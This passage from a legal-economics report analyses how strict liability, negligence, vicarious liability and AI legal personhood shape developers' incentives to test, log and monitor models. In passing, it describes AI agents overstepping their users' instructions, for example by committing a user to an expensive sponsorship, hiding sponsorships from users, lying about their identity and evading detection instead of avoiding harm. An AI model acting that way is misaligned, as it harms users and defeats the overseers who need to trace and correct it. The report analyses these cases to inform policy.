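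Evidence of causation also costs the company more under strict liability, because the company cannot defend itself by using its test records to show that it was diligent. The table extends the example, again assuming that courts applying a negligence rule treat testing and fixing as reasonable care and an untested release as careless.

| Liability rule | How often victims prove causation | Developer's cost if it tests and fixes | Developer's cost if it doesn't test |
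|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Always | $4.5m | $5m |
| Strict liability | 80% with test records, 20% without | $4m | $1m |
| Negligence | Always | $2m | $5m |
| Negligence | 80% with test records, 20% without | $2m | $1m |

When proof depends on test records, the developer chooses not to test under either rule, which saves it $3 million under strict liability and $1 million under negligence. If victims could prove half the harms without test records, instead of a fifth, not testing would cost the developer $2.5 million. It would then test under negligence but not under strict liability.

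These figures favour negligence because they assume that courts always recognise diligence. Wagner found that manufacturers could not rely on courts to do so. Some American courts gave a complete defence to a company whose research was "state of the art", while others gave none, and the plaintiff usually chose where to sue. A company whose testing fell slightly short lost the defence, and the plaintiff could then use the company's own results against it. If juries in the example found the developer careless half the time after it had tested and fixed the model, testing would cost it $3 million under negligence.

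The figures also assume that a developer that did not test is liable for all the harm from the flaw, even though the fix would have prevented only half of it. If courts made the developer pay only for that half, not testing would cost it $500,000 in the last row. A negligence rule therefore encourages testing much more where judges require less proof of causation from plaintiffs who have strong evidence of carelessness, as Judge Calabresi did in *Zuchowicz*.

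In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of the standard of care behind it. This could help developers predict when they will get credit for diligence, but it would do little for research that finds a problem nobody yet knows how to fix.

The same incentives affect monitoring after release. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer can publish its model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) so that anyone can download and run it, or keep the model on its own servers, where it can log what users do. Publishing the weights makes misuse more likely. It also makes misuse harder to trace, because the victims of a cyberattack will struggle to show which model the attacker used.

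Suppose the expected harm is $10 million with logged access and $20 million with published weights, and victims can trace 80% of the harm to the developer with logs but only 20% without them. A strictly liable developer expects to pay $8 million if it keeps logs and $4 million if it publishes the weights, so strict liability gives it a reason to choose the riskier release. Under negligence, it expects to pay $4 million for publishing if courts consider publishing careless, and nothing for logged access if courts consider logged access reasonable.

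Courts would not necessarily consider publishing a model's weights careless. Ramakrishnan notes that published weights let independent researchers study a model's safety and internal workings. A rule that moves developers towards logged access may therefore improve their own monitoring but reduce what outsiders can learn about how models work.

### Lawsuits as a source of information

Lawsuits can also reveal information that a company would have kept private. Engstrom (2022), in *Facilitating the Information-Forcing Function of Tort Law*, discusses an argument by Elizabeth Chamblee Burch and Alexandra Lahav that tort cases often transfer information as well as money. During discovery, a stage before trial, plaintiffs in American courts can demand a company's internal documents and question its staff under oath.

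Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, argue that an advantage of negligence is that lawsuits help other people judge whether to trust a company. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness must investigate whether the company could reasonably have avoided the harm and how its practices compare with those of its competitors. Under strict liability, she only has to show that the company's activity harmed her, which gives other people little basis for that judgment.

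Jacob and Shapira open with an example from medical malpractice. In the 1990s, several countries considered reforming their malpractice laws, and some doctors' organisations lobbied for strict liability, even though it would have made cases against doctors easier to win. Jacob and Shapira argue that insurance usually covers damages but not the loss of patients who leave after a court finds that a doctor fell below professional standards, a finding that strict liability doesn't require.

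In Shavell's model of activity levels, a company that meets the standard of care ignores the remaining harm when it decides how much of a risky activity to do. Jacob and Shapira add that customers may leave a company once a court has found it careless. If they are right, negligence can reduce the amount of risky activity. An AI developer could also lose deployers and employees after such a ruling.

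But in their account, a lawsuit damages a company's reputation only if it reveals something new, the news reaches enough people, the source is credible, and people take what happened as a sign of how the company will behave in future. A confidential settlement can keep the new information from coming out, and most tort claims settle.

In *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes*, Fluet and Mungan (2025) formalized the argument. They found that outsiders learn more from negligence judgments than from strict liability judgments only if the evidence about the defendant's conduct is good enough. If it is poor, the inquiry into fault adds noise, and strict liability judgments may be more informative. Early AI cases could easily have this problem, because juries will have few settled practices against which to judge a developer's testing.

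Ramakrishnan accepts that plaintiffs' investigations matter and cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds on how they have helped start car recalls. But he expects punitive damages to keep plaintiffs investigating, as he argued in defence of his malfunction doctrine. He also objects on moral grounds to making a victim with a strong case bear extra expense and uncertainty so that the public can learn more.

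Legal discovery can uncover only research that was actually done, and a developer that expects a thorough search of its files has more reason not to do the research. Negligence liability helps produce this information only if courts treat the failure to investigate as careless in itself.

### Making ignorance more expensive

One remedy is to make a developer pay extra damages if it failed to investigate. In the strict liability case where victims prove 20% of harms without test records, not testing costs the developer $1 million and testing costs $4 million. Damages against a developer that didn't test would therefore have to be more than four times the harm to make testing the less expensive choice. That is over $200 million for each $50 million accident that a victim proved. Some developers could not pay that much, and before awarding extra damages, a court would have to decide which tests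 the developer should have run.

Wagner would instead change who has to prove causation. Under her proposal, plaintiffs would have to show that the manufacturer had not done a minimum of testing, that they were exposed to the product in normal use, and that they suffered serious harm that the product might have caused. The court would then presume that the product caused the harm, and the manufacturer would have to prove otherwise. A manufacturer that had done the minimum would face the ordinary rules, and one that had tested comprehensively and found its product safe would be immune from suit. Companies would have five to ten years to prepare.

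If this presumption let victims of an untested model prove every harm, not testing would cost the developer $5 million, so it would choose to test for $4 million. Courts have occasionally done something similar without a general rule. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), a Missouri appeals court excused gaps in the plaintiffs' proof because a chemical plant had failed to record its toxic releases. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that kept no logs.

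The presumption encourages manufacturers to do the minimum testing but little more. Wagner concedes that a manufacturer with a worrying first result would have almost no reason under liability law to investigate further, because victims would again need extensive evidence to win. She wanted a panel of scientists to set the minimum and suggested using a single laboratory screening test until they did. For AI, a panel could list tests for known dangers, such as helping users make weapons. Setting a minimum amount of research into why models deceive people would be much harder, because nobody has a standard method for answering that question.

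Legislators could also require outside evaluation. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to liability rules will remove the incentive to avoid knowledge, and he calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to make sure developers investigate risks properly. In the example, liability would work well once someone had ordered the test. A developer that knew of the flaw would fix it, because it would expect to pay $15 million if it did and $20 million if it didn't.

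Such a system may achieve little in practice, judging by the history of chemical regulation. According to figures Wagner cites, the US Environmental Protection Agency had required tests for only 4% of new chemicals through 1983. By 1987, government programmes had completed animal cancer studies on 308 of the 594 substances agencies had nominated, and each study took roughly six to eight years. AI evaluators can work much faster, but they would need enough staff and access to keep up with developers, who also replace their products much faster.

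The law could instead protect developers that investigate, for example by barring plaintiffs from using the results of voluntary tests. In the example, this protection alone would not lead the developer to test. If victims could prove 20% of harms whether or not the developer tested, not testing would still cost it $1 million, while testing would cost at least $2 million. The developer would test only if victims could prove more than 80% of harms by other means. The protection would also cause victims who needed the test results as proof to lose their cases.

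Immunity is a stronger form of protection, and some laws and bills already offer AI developers a safe harbour. Lee finds that immunity for harm nobody could have known about removes the distortions in her model, and that strict liability can do the same only with punitive damages tailored to the circumstances. To grant this immunity, a court would have to distinguish what the developer could not have known from what it chose not to learn. Wagner's version avoids this problem by granting immunity to a company that tested comprehensively and found its product safe. But a developer that finds a flaw doesn't qualify, so developers have a reason to choose tests that are unlikely to find one.

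## Models of vicarious liability and the penalty for control

An employer that is vicariously liable for its employees' wrongs has a reason to supervise them. But supervision also uncovers wrongs that nobody would otherwise have noticed, and the employer then has to pay for those too. Vicarious liability also depends on a right to control the agent, so if the doctrine is applied to AI, a developer may be able to avoid liability by giving up control.

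### Why employers pay for employees' wrongs

Lawyers call the party that directs the work the principal and the party that does it the agent. An employee who injures someone is personally liable, so economists have asked why it matters whether the employer is liable too. If both could afford to pay and could bargain easily, the employer's liability would make little difference, because they would agree between themselves who bears the cost. According to Kraakman's review *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), Alan Sykes's *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984) and related work found that employer liability matters mainly because employees have limited wealth. A driver with $10,000 in savings who could do $1 million of harm has too little reason to be careful. If his employer doesn't have to pay either, it has little reason to make him more careful.

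A liable employer can hire careful people, train them, supervise them and dismiss those who take risks. It often knows more about the dangers than its employees do, and it may judge their conduct more accurately than a court would. It also pays for the wrongs it cannot prevent, so it considers that cost when deciding how much business to do.

This argument is weaker if the principal can't observe what the agent does. Sykes noted that liability may even reduce safety in that case, because the agent expects to pay less for its own carelessness. The traditional American doctrine covers agents whose behaviour the principal has a legal right to control, which generally excludes independent contractors.

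An AI agent is an extreme case of an agent that cannot pay damages. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. Liability can make it safer only by influencing the people and companies that build and use it.

### How monitoring can increase a firm's liability

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) showed that vicarious liability can discourage the supervision it is supposed to encourage. Suppose a firm's employees commit 10 frauds a year, the authorities detect 20% of them, and the firm pays $1 million for each one detected. The firm expects to pay $2 million a year. If monitoring cut the number of frauds to 6 but raised the detection rate to 60%, the firm would expect to pay $3.6 million (6 × 60% × $1 million). Preventing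 four frauds would thus cost the firm $1.6 million in added liability, plus the cost of monitoring.

A larger penalty doesn't help. At $5 million for each detected fraud, the firm expects to pay $10 million without monitoring and $18 million with it. With these detection rates, monitoring reduces the firm's liability only if it cuts the number of frauds to three or fewer.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. The recordings deter some fraud, but they also provide evidence of the fraud that still happens. They note that the US government used trading records and taped calls from the investment firm Princeton Newport to build its case against the firm.

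The problem does not affect every precaution. A lock on a drug warehouse makes theft harder without making the remaining thefts easier to detect. Arlen and Kraakman call such precautions preventive measures, and they think strict vicarious liability usually gives firms good incentives to take them, because a firm knows better than a court which ones are worth taking. They call monitoring, investigating and reporting policing measures, because these increase the chance that someone will be penalized for a wrong.

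For an AI developer, making an agent ask for confirmation before it spends money is preventive, while keeping logs and reviewing them afterwards is policing. A vicariously liable developer therefore has a clear reason to constrain its systems but may have a reason not to log what they do. Research into why a model deceives people could lead to a fix or help a plaintiff prove that the model was at fault. Kraakman reports a related result by Chu and Qian (1995) that a principal that pays only when its agent was negligent has a strong incentive to withhold its monitoring records from the court.

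Monitoring also works differently on software than on employees. Employees commit fewer frauds when they expect to be caught, but they may doubt that the firm is checking. AI monitoring mostly works by letting the developer block an action or correct the model. If a monitor stops a fraud before it happens, the developer has nothing to pay for. Arlen's result is therefore more relevant to reviewing logs afterward than to blocking harmful actions.

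### Lower penalties for firms that monitor and report

Arlen and Kraakman propose a high penalty for firms that neglect policing and a lower one for firms that monitor, investigate and report what they find. The lower penalty equals the harm divided by the probability of detection under good monitoring. If each fraud does $1 million of harm and good monitoring detects 60% of frauds, the penalty is $1 million ÷ 60%, or about $1.67 million, for each fraud detected. If employees still commit six frauds, the firm expects to pay 6 × 60% × $1.67 million, or $6 million, which equals the harm those frauds do.

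The high penalty must also be large enough to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose outsiders would discover a concealed fraud 20% of the time. A firm that has found a fraud can report it and pay $1.67 million, or hide it and face a 20% chance of paying the high penalty. It will report only if the high penalty is above about $8.3 million, so the last row of the table uses $9 million.

| Rule | Penalty per detected fraud | Expected liability without monitoring | Expected liability with monitoring |
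|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, fixed penalty | $1m | $2m | $3.6m |
| Strict liability, larger fixed penalty | $5m | $10m | $18m |
| Negligence | $5m, but only if the firm did not monitor | $10m | $0 |
| Reduced penalty for monitoring and reporting | $9m, or $1.67m for a firm that does both | $18m | $6m |

A negligence rule also leads the firm to monitor, but the firm then ignores the remaining $6 million of harm when it decides how much business to do. Under the reduced penalty, the firm still pays for that harm.

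Another solution is to bar the use of a firm's monitoring records against it. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had some protection of this kind for companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that firms would trust officials to ignore what they had learned from the records. If the authorities could use only their own evidence, they would detect little wrongdoing, and the penalties needed to deter it would be larger than many firms could pay.

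One drawback of the reduced penalty is that courts have to decide whether the firm's monitoring was good enough, which is as hard as deciding whether it was negligent. Arlen and Kraakman reply that even a poorly specified duty produces some monitoring, whereas strict liability with a fixed penalty may produce none. The 1991 federal sentencing guidelines for companies already reduced fines for firms with compliance programmes, but Arlen and Kraakman concluded that the guidelines did not give firms adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

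Arlen and Kraakman focus on crimes and intentional wrongs, for which a fine can be larger than the harm. Ordinary tort damages only cover the victim's loss. A civil court could produce a similar effect by ordering developers that monitor and report to pay only compensation, and ordering the rest to pay punitive damages as well. In the example, punitive damages would have to exceed $4 million, on top of the $1 million in compensation, for hiding a fraud to cost the firm more than reporting it.

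### Who the principal is when the agent is software

The user is the most obvious principal, because the AI agent is carrying out the user's task. But users often don't know how the agent will do it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. For Yao, the crucial question is whether Heyneman had accepted sponsorship as a way of getting there or the agent had chosen it without asking him.

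Employment law has a similar doctrine, "frolic and detour", for an employee who departs from the job. Ordinarily, an employer does not pay for harm caused during a frolic. Yao applies the doctrine to AI systems that drift away from anything the user approved, such as a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm. Yao combines it with strict product liability, so that the developer may have to pay when the user does not. Courts would rely mainly on the interaction log to find where the system departed from what the user approved, which again gives a developer a reason not to keep a log. Yao's proposed standard of care for developers would therefore require logging.

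The developer may also be an agent instead of a principal. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes an interpretation in which a customer who uses an AI system to make purchases is the principal, and the company providing the system is the customer's agent. The company would then be legally liable, although a customer who accepted an unauthorised purchase afterwards might be treated as having approved it.

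Neither arrangement captures how much a developer still influences a system that is supposedly working for someone else. The legal scholar Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because their influence is persistent and extensive but hidden and incomplete. She argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for such a party and that courts and lawmakers should adapt it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, also count platform providers and advertisers as shadow principals. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship from users.

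Cheong and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that agency law fits at all. The law assumes one principal and one agent, but an AI system is shaped by the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer of the application and the user. The test for whether an employee was acting within the job is also hard to apply to AI. Courts consider, for example, whether the employee was serving a personal purpose, and they may treat drunkenness at work as part of a sailor's job but not a truck driver's. Neither factor applies to an AI agent. Even so, Cheong and colleagues accept the idea behind the doctrine, that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

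Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would use agency law to identify problems and software to solve them. For example, an online shop's interface can limit the requests an AI agent can make. That may prevent some harm, but it doesn't determine who pays for any remaining harm.

### Avoiding liability by giving up control

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a warning that agency law could create perverse incentives, because a principal is less likely to be liable for a more autonomous agent. The operator of an AI system could then escape liability by failing to control it.

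This danger depends on whether courts look at the control a company uses or the control it has a right to use. If the right is enough, a developer that runs a model on its own servers cannot escape vicarious liability by failing to monitor it. It would have to give up the right itself, which it does if it publishes the model's weights. Ramakrishnan compares a developer that does this to a charity that gives a young man job training and is not liable if he later commits a tort while working for somebody else. The developer would escape vicarious liability even if it published the model without any safeguards and the model then helped a user make a biological weapon.

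In the earlier example, the expected harm was $10 million if the developer kept the model on its servers and $20 million if it published the weights. Suppose half the harm in the first case comes from wrongs that the model commits within the scope of its work for the developer. A vicariously liable developer then expects to pay $5 million if it keeps the model on its servers and nothing if it publishes the weights, even if every victim can trace the harm to that model. Publishing also means giving up some access fees, so this saving will not always lead the developer to publish. Lenders and parent companies face a similar choice where controlling a business makes them liable for it, as do online platforms deciding whether to moderate users' posts.

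Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to pay for it. Relevant evidence would include access to safety test results and the ability to change the system's design. A developer can do little about a copy that someone has already downloaded, but before release it could have tested the model, trained it differently or kept the weights private. If courts considered what the developer could have done before release, it could not escape liability by publishing the weights.

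Kolt also draws on an existing rule that makes a principal liable for negligently selecting, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule for AI would cover decisions made before release. But it would be a form of negligence, so it would have the same weakness as other negligence rules when courts cannot check whether a precaution was taken.

Extending strict vicarious liability to published models could bring back the problem Sykes identified. A developer that cannot see how others use its model cannot supervise them, so the extra liability would mainly affect what it does before release. Businesses running the model might become less careful if they expected the developer to share the cost.

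### Judging the model instead of its developer

Even when the developer counts as the principal, its liability under the doctrine still depends on what the model did wrong. Ramakrishnan argues that this can reward the wrong precautions. In one of his cases, a model has a powerful hacking ability useful for both defence and attack. The developer can either train the model to refuse when it detects signs of bad intent, or verify users' identities and give those who pass a version that answers readily, whatever they seem to intend.

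Suppose a developer can either have its model refuse suspicious requests, which leaves $10 million of expected harm, or check users' identities, which leaves $6 million. A user who tricks the refusing model may have deceived it despite its reasonable care, so suppose courts find the model at fault for 30% of the harm. The model used with identity checks ignores signs of bad intent, so suppose courts find it at fault for all of the harm. The developer expects to pay $3 million with refusals and $6 million with identity checks, so it chooses refusals, the more dangerous option. This happens because courts judge only the model and ignore the identity checks, which are the developer's own precaution.

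In another case, a developer offers two chatbots on the same website. A user tells one of them things that suggest she is suicidal, and it stores the conversation. A week later she asks the other for information that helps her kill herself, and it answers. The second chatbot had no access to the earlier conversation, so it was arguably not negligent, and the developer faces less liability than if she had used the same chatbot twice. The developer therefore reduces its liability by splitting the service and by not passing warnings between models. A court could treat all the models on a website as one agent, but a developer with two websites would then face less liability than a developer with one.

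Adding ordinary negligence liability would help, because a court could then ask whether the developer should have monitored for suicidal users across all its models. Ramakrishnan accepts this but notes that vicarious liability would still distort incentives.

He also doubts that courts could say when a model has been negligent. A model might produce a diagnosis without reasoning that a court could follow and criticise. Some scholars would instead compare its error rate with that of human professionals. But if nearly all doctors use the same model, their error rate is the model's error rate, so the model can never fall below the standard.

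General-purpose models make the comparison harder still. If an AI assistant that runs a house malfunctions and burns it down, a court has no obvious human job to compare the assistant's work with. The court could compare the assistant with other AI systems, but it would have to decide whether those systems should share the assistant's design, use similar computing power or do similar work. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to choose. Cheong and colleagues note that licensing exams, malpractice cases and professional codes define what a competent surgeon does, whereas AI benchmarks rank models without setting a minimum standard of conduct.

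The choice of baseline would also affect research. If courts compared a model with its competitors, a developer whose model made an average number of mistakes would pay for none of them, even if it could have learned through research how to prevent many of them.

### Wrongs that negligence law misses

The baseline problem mostly does not arise when a model does something that would be an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as hiring a hitman. Ramakrishnan thinks a court can reasonably say that a model pursuing a goal intended such an act, whether or not the model is conscious.

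He concedes that vicarious liability has an advantage, because it could cover harms that American negligence law usually does not. These include fraud that costs a stranger only money, and severe distress to a child after a chatbot engages in sexual conversations with her. A shop's AI system might also wrongly lock in a customer suspected of stealing, and negligence law generally gives no claim for careless imprisonment. If the developer were vicariously liable for its model's equivalent of an intentional tort, these victims could recover without proving that the developer had been careless.

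Ramakrishnan still prefers to extend the developer's duty of care. Vicarious liability would not reach others who contributed to the harm but are not plausibly the model's principal, such as a commercial testing firm that grossly failed to check whether the model was prone to fraud, or a company that supplied bad training data.

If vicarious liability covered only conduct that would be an intentional tort, courts would not need a baseline of reasonable behaviour. But fraud, which is one such tort, is the kind of hidden wrong for which Arlen's result matters most. A developer that had to pay for every fraud its agents were found to have committed could save money by keeping fewer logs, unless courts reduced its liability when it monitored the agents and reported what it found.

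## Models of insolvency and of liability that stops at the AI entity

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so liability gives it no reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled this and found that under strict liability, a company takes too little care whenever its assets are smaller than the harm it could do. Under negligence, it takes too little care only if its assets fall below a threshold lower than the harm. A company that meets the standard of care owes nothing, so even one that could never pay for an accident may take precautions to protect its assets.

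Even the richest AI developers could have this problem. Ramakrishnan imagines one with just under $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release.

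### A $200 billion harm and a $5 billion developer

In a second example, Ramakrishnan gives a developer $5 billion in assets and a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in harm. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%. An advanced regime costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. He concludes that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes. He doesn't work out which regime the developer would choose, so the costs in the table and the choices that follow are this report's calculations from his figures. Each cost is the safety spending plus the chance of disaster times the most that victims could collect.

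| Safety regime | Risk | Expected harm | Cost if a developer with $5bn is strictly liable | Cost if only an entity with $50m is strictly liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4bn | $100m | $1m |
| Basic, $10m | 1% | $2bn | $60m | $10.5m |
| Advanced, $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $75m | $50.25m |
| Comprehensive, $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m | $200.05m |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but the strictly liable developer buys the basic one. Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive regime would cost an extra $150 million and reduce expected harm by $800 million, but it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $20 million.

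Under negligence, the result depends on the standard of care. If courts require the advanced regime, the developer buys it, because $50 million is less than the $60 million it would expect to spend and lose with the basic one. If courts require the comprehensive regime, the developer chooses to be negligent and buys the basic one, so the more demanding standard leaves the public less safe. Because the developer expects to lose only $100 million even with no precautions, liability that is imposed after a disaster and limited to the developer's assets cannot make a $200 million regime worth buying.

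An entity holding only $50 million buys no safety regime under either rule, because it expects to lose $1 million without precautions and the cheapest regime costs $10 million.

Developers also can't be sure what a jury will consider careful. Suppose juries always find a developer negligent if it has only the basic regime, but sometimes excuse it if it has the advanced one. The developer then buys the advanced regime only if it expects juries to excuse it more than 60% of the time. Ramakrishnan similarly says the incentive depends on how closely courts' judgments follow the reductions in risk.

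He adds that a negligence rule gives a company's lawyers more influence over safety. A general counsel can tell the company's leaders that following the best testing practices may save the company from bankruptcy. Under strict liability, the general counsel can't make that argument, and more of the decisions fall to businesspeople and programmers, who may worry less about the risk. His malfunction doctrine, which makes it easier for a plaintiff to prove carelessness, would preserve some of the incentive to be careful because the developer could still persuade a jury that it had been.

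Some economists disagree that negligence handles insolvency better. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care costs money, and to less when care takes only effort. A company that would lose everything in an accident pays for safety partly with money that victims would otherwise have collected. This effect is small in the example, changing each of the developer's costs by less than $1 million, because the disaster is so unlikely. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also reject the general claim in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, finding that negligence can leave society either better or worse off than strict liability.

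### Companies already close to ruin

Insolvency can also make a company seek out risk. Suppose a developer has $5 billion but owes $6 billion to the victims of an earlier accident. A cautious product would earn it $500 million, which would all go to the victims. A risky release has a 30% chance of earning $4 billion and a 70% chance of losing $3 billion, for an average loss of $900 million. But the owners prefer the risky release, because they keep $3 billion after paying the debt if it succeeds and are no worse off if it fails. The victims would receive $5.5 billion under the cautious plan but only $3.2 billion on average under the risky one.

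A developer can become reckless before its debts exceed its assets. In Ramakrishnan's example, a strictly liable developer with less than $1 billion would not buy even the basic regime. Paying a large judgment can therefore weaken a company's incentive to be careful, even though the prospect of paying one makes other companies more careful. Companies can also choose to limit what they stand to lose by borrowing heavily from secured lenders, who are repaid before accident victims in bankruptcy.

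### Making the AI system a legal person

Entity liability can create the same problem by design, because victims can collect only from the AI entity's limited assets, not from the developer. Its supporters think this is worthwhile for harms that nobody can trace to a human mistake.

In February 2017, the European Parliament suggested giving the most advanced AI systems the legal status of "electronic persons", which would make them liable for damage they caused. The European Commission never endorsed the idea. Novelli (2023) writes in *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context* that this was because many people thought existing liability rules and preventive controls could deal with the risks, and because the EU has no power to decide who counts as a person under its member states' laws.

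A legislature could adopt such a status without deciding whether AI systems are conscious. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish natural persons, whose rights rest on facts about what they are, from fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates for its own purposes. Entity liability requires only fictional personhood. They report that the law treats AI systems as objects everywhere it has addressed the question.

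Novelli's version would give an AI system its own assets, contributed by the people and companies that develop, supply and use it. The system would appear in a public register, with a certificate describing features such as its autonomy and error rate. Some systems, such as trading agents, could earn money to add to their assets. If the system caused an accident through its own unpredictable behaviour, the victim would collect from those assets without having to prove that any human was careless.

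He would keep ordinary liability for clear mistakes in programming, manufacturing or use, because otherwise the scheme would encourage people to conceal malpractice. But he concedes that it may be hard to show that a failure came entirely from the machine. This division of liability may also discourage developers from studying the causes of errors, even though the certificate rewards them for measuring error rates. A developer that finds out why its system failed may uncover a mistake it has to pay for, while the loss from an unexplained failure is more likely to fall on the AI system's assets.

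In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, argues that courts should look for a responsible human first, even if the AI system is sentient and intended the harm. The argument is that people who build AI already know it may act on its own, so they should answer for the consequences.

She acknowledges that this will sometimes be difficult. If an employee exceeds his authority, the victim can at least sue him, but there is no employee to sue if an AI agent exceeds its authority. Forrest suggests holding the person closest in the chain of causation responsible, on the theory that autonomous behaviour was a known risk. She also expects that some AI systems will spread across many unrelated computers, including some whose owners don't know they are hosting them. A court might be unable to trace such a system's actions to a human.

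### Algorithmic corporations

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from a similar problem, using a hypothetical AI assistant that offers to improve a user's home internet connection. When the user accepts, the assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' models and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which system approved the connection or for whom it was working.

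Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. The AI system in charge would sign the A-corp's actions with a secret digital key and could give other AI systems limited permissions, such as to spend up to $100 or to inspect a network without changing it. A public registry would record the human owners and let banks and other businesses check these permissions.

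The proposal would give victims an identifiable defendant and a human owner whom investigators can find. The A-corp could not defend itself by arguing that one of its AI agents had exceeded its authority, as an employer sometimes can, because the law would treat every signed action as the A-corp's own. The signatures would also help with monitoring by recording which permission led to an action, and the spending limits would constrain what each agent could do.

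The third, more unusual benefit is that liability would act on the AI system itself. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI system with a goal needs money and computing power to pursue it. If the A-corp has to pay damages, the systems running it have fewer resources left for their goals, so they have a reason to avoid committing torts and to check other AI systems before giving them permissions. The argument assumes that AI systems act consistently to achieve goals, but not that they feel fear or want anything in a human sense.

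One argument for this is that humans cannot supervise everything an AI agent does. Cullen (2022), in *Law-Following AI 4*, points out that a human employee who injures someone is usually liable along with the employer. If the law makes only an AI agent's principal liable, the agent faces fewer constraints than a human doing the same work.

Cullen also points out that a capable AI system can reduce its expected liability by avoiding detection instead of avoiding harm, so he prefers systems that developers design to follow the law directly. A-corps are vulnerable to this too, because an action without a valid digital signature doesn't legally count as the A-corp's. An agent that breaks into a stranger's network could leave the action unsigned.

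Arbel and colleagues recognise that some AI systems will lie about their identity, and that the people who make and use AI will often prefer its actions to be hard to trace. Their proposal would eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to register, and penalise businesses that fail to check credentials. These rules would make it difficult for an unregistered agent to buy goods or computing power, but they would do less to protect the owner of the hacked network, who never agreed to deal with the agent.

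The A-corp's assets also limit the AI system's incentive to avoid harm. If an AI system controls $50 million and its plan has a 2% chance of doing $200 billion of harm, it weighs only $1 million of expected losses against whatever the plan would achieve. The human owner can weaken the incentive further by withdrawing money. Arbel and colleagues mention that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp, although existing law lets creditors reverse some transfers meant to avoid paying them.

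### Replacing the developer's liability or adding to it

The main objection to entity liability is that it protects the people who made the system. The legal scholar Nadia Banteka criticises proposals to give AI systems more legal rights and duties as they become more autonomous. Such a rule could protect developers most when their systems are most autonomous, and so perhaps most dangerous. Developers might then release more autonomous systems to gain that protection and have less reason to test them. Banteka would instead give more autonomous systems a narrower legal status.

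This objection is strongest when the entity is liable instead of the developer. In the $200 billion example, a developer that could lose only the $50 million it had put into the entity would not pay for any safety regime, so the risk would stay at 2%.

Suppose instead that the entity is strictly liable up to $50 million and the developer is also liable if it was negligent. If courts require the advanced regime, the developer buys it for $50 million and expects to lose another $250,000 through the entity. With the basic regime, its spending and expected losses would total about $60 million. The entity therefore doesn't weaken the incentive negligence liability provides, and victims of a careful developer can collect $50 million they would not otherwise receive.

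Novelli's scheme and A-corps both belong to this second group. Arbel and colleagues would give an A-corp's owners limited liability, so they would normally lose only what they invested, but a person who negligently created a harmful AI system would remain liable. The owner would often be the business or person using an agent, not the developer that trained its model. The developer's incentives would then come mostly from negligence law, which has difficulty with precautions that courts cannot observe. If developers were already strictly liable, replacing that rule with A-corps and negligence would weaken their incentives in some cases.

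Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly on the ground that making an owner pay for harm he could not have prevented deters nothing. Such liability would not make him take more precautions, but it could reduce his activity level, since he could choose not to use the agent.

### Minimum capital, piercing the shield and officer liability

One remedy is to require a minimum amount of capital before anyone can run a risky system. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements can improve a company's precautions and its decision whether to engage in an activity. They can also exclude companies with few assets whose activities would benefit society.

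The example shows how much capital might be necessary. A strictly liable developer buys the basic regime once it has $1 billion, the advanced one at $8 billion and the comprehensive one at $37.5 billion. Under negligence, it would meet a comprehensive standard at $30 billion. These sums are much smaller than the $200 billion harm, but requiring them would exclude most companies, and regulators would have to estimate the risks to set the right amount.

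Capital also affects precautions and release decisions differently. A strictly liable developer with $37.5 billion takes the best available precautions, which still leave $200 million of expected harm. It would expect to pay only $37.5 million of that, so it might release a system whose benefits don't justify the risk. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the difference without requiring the developer to hold as much capital itself.

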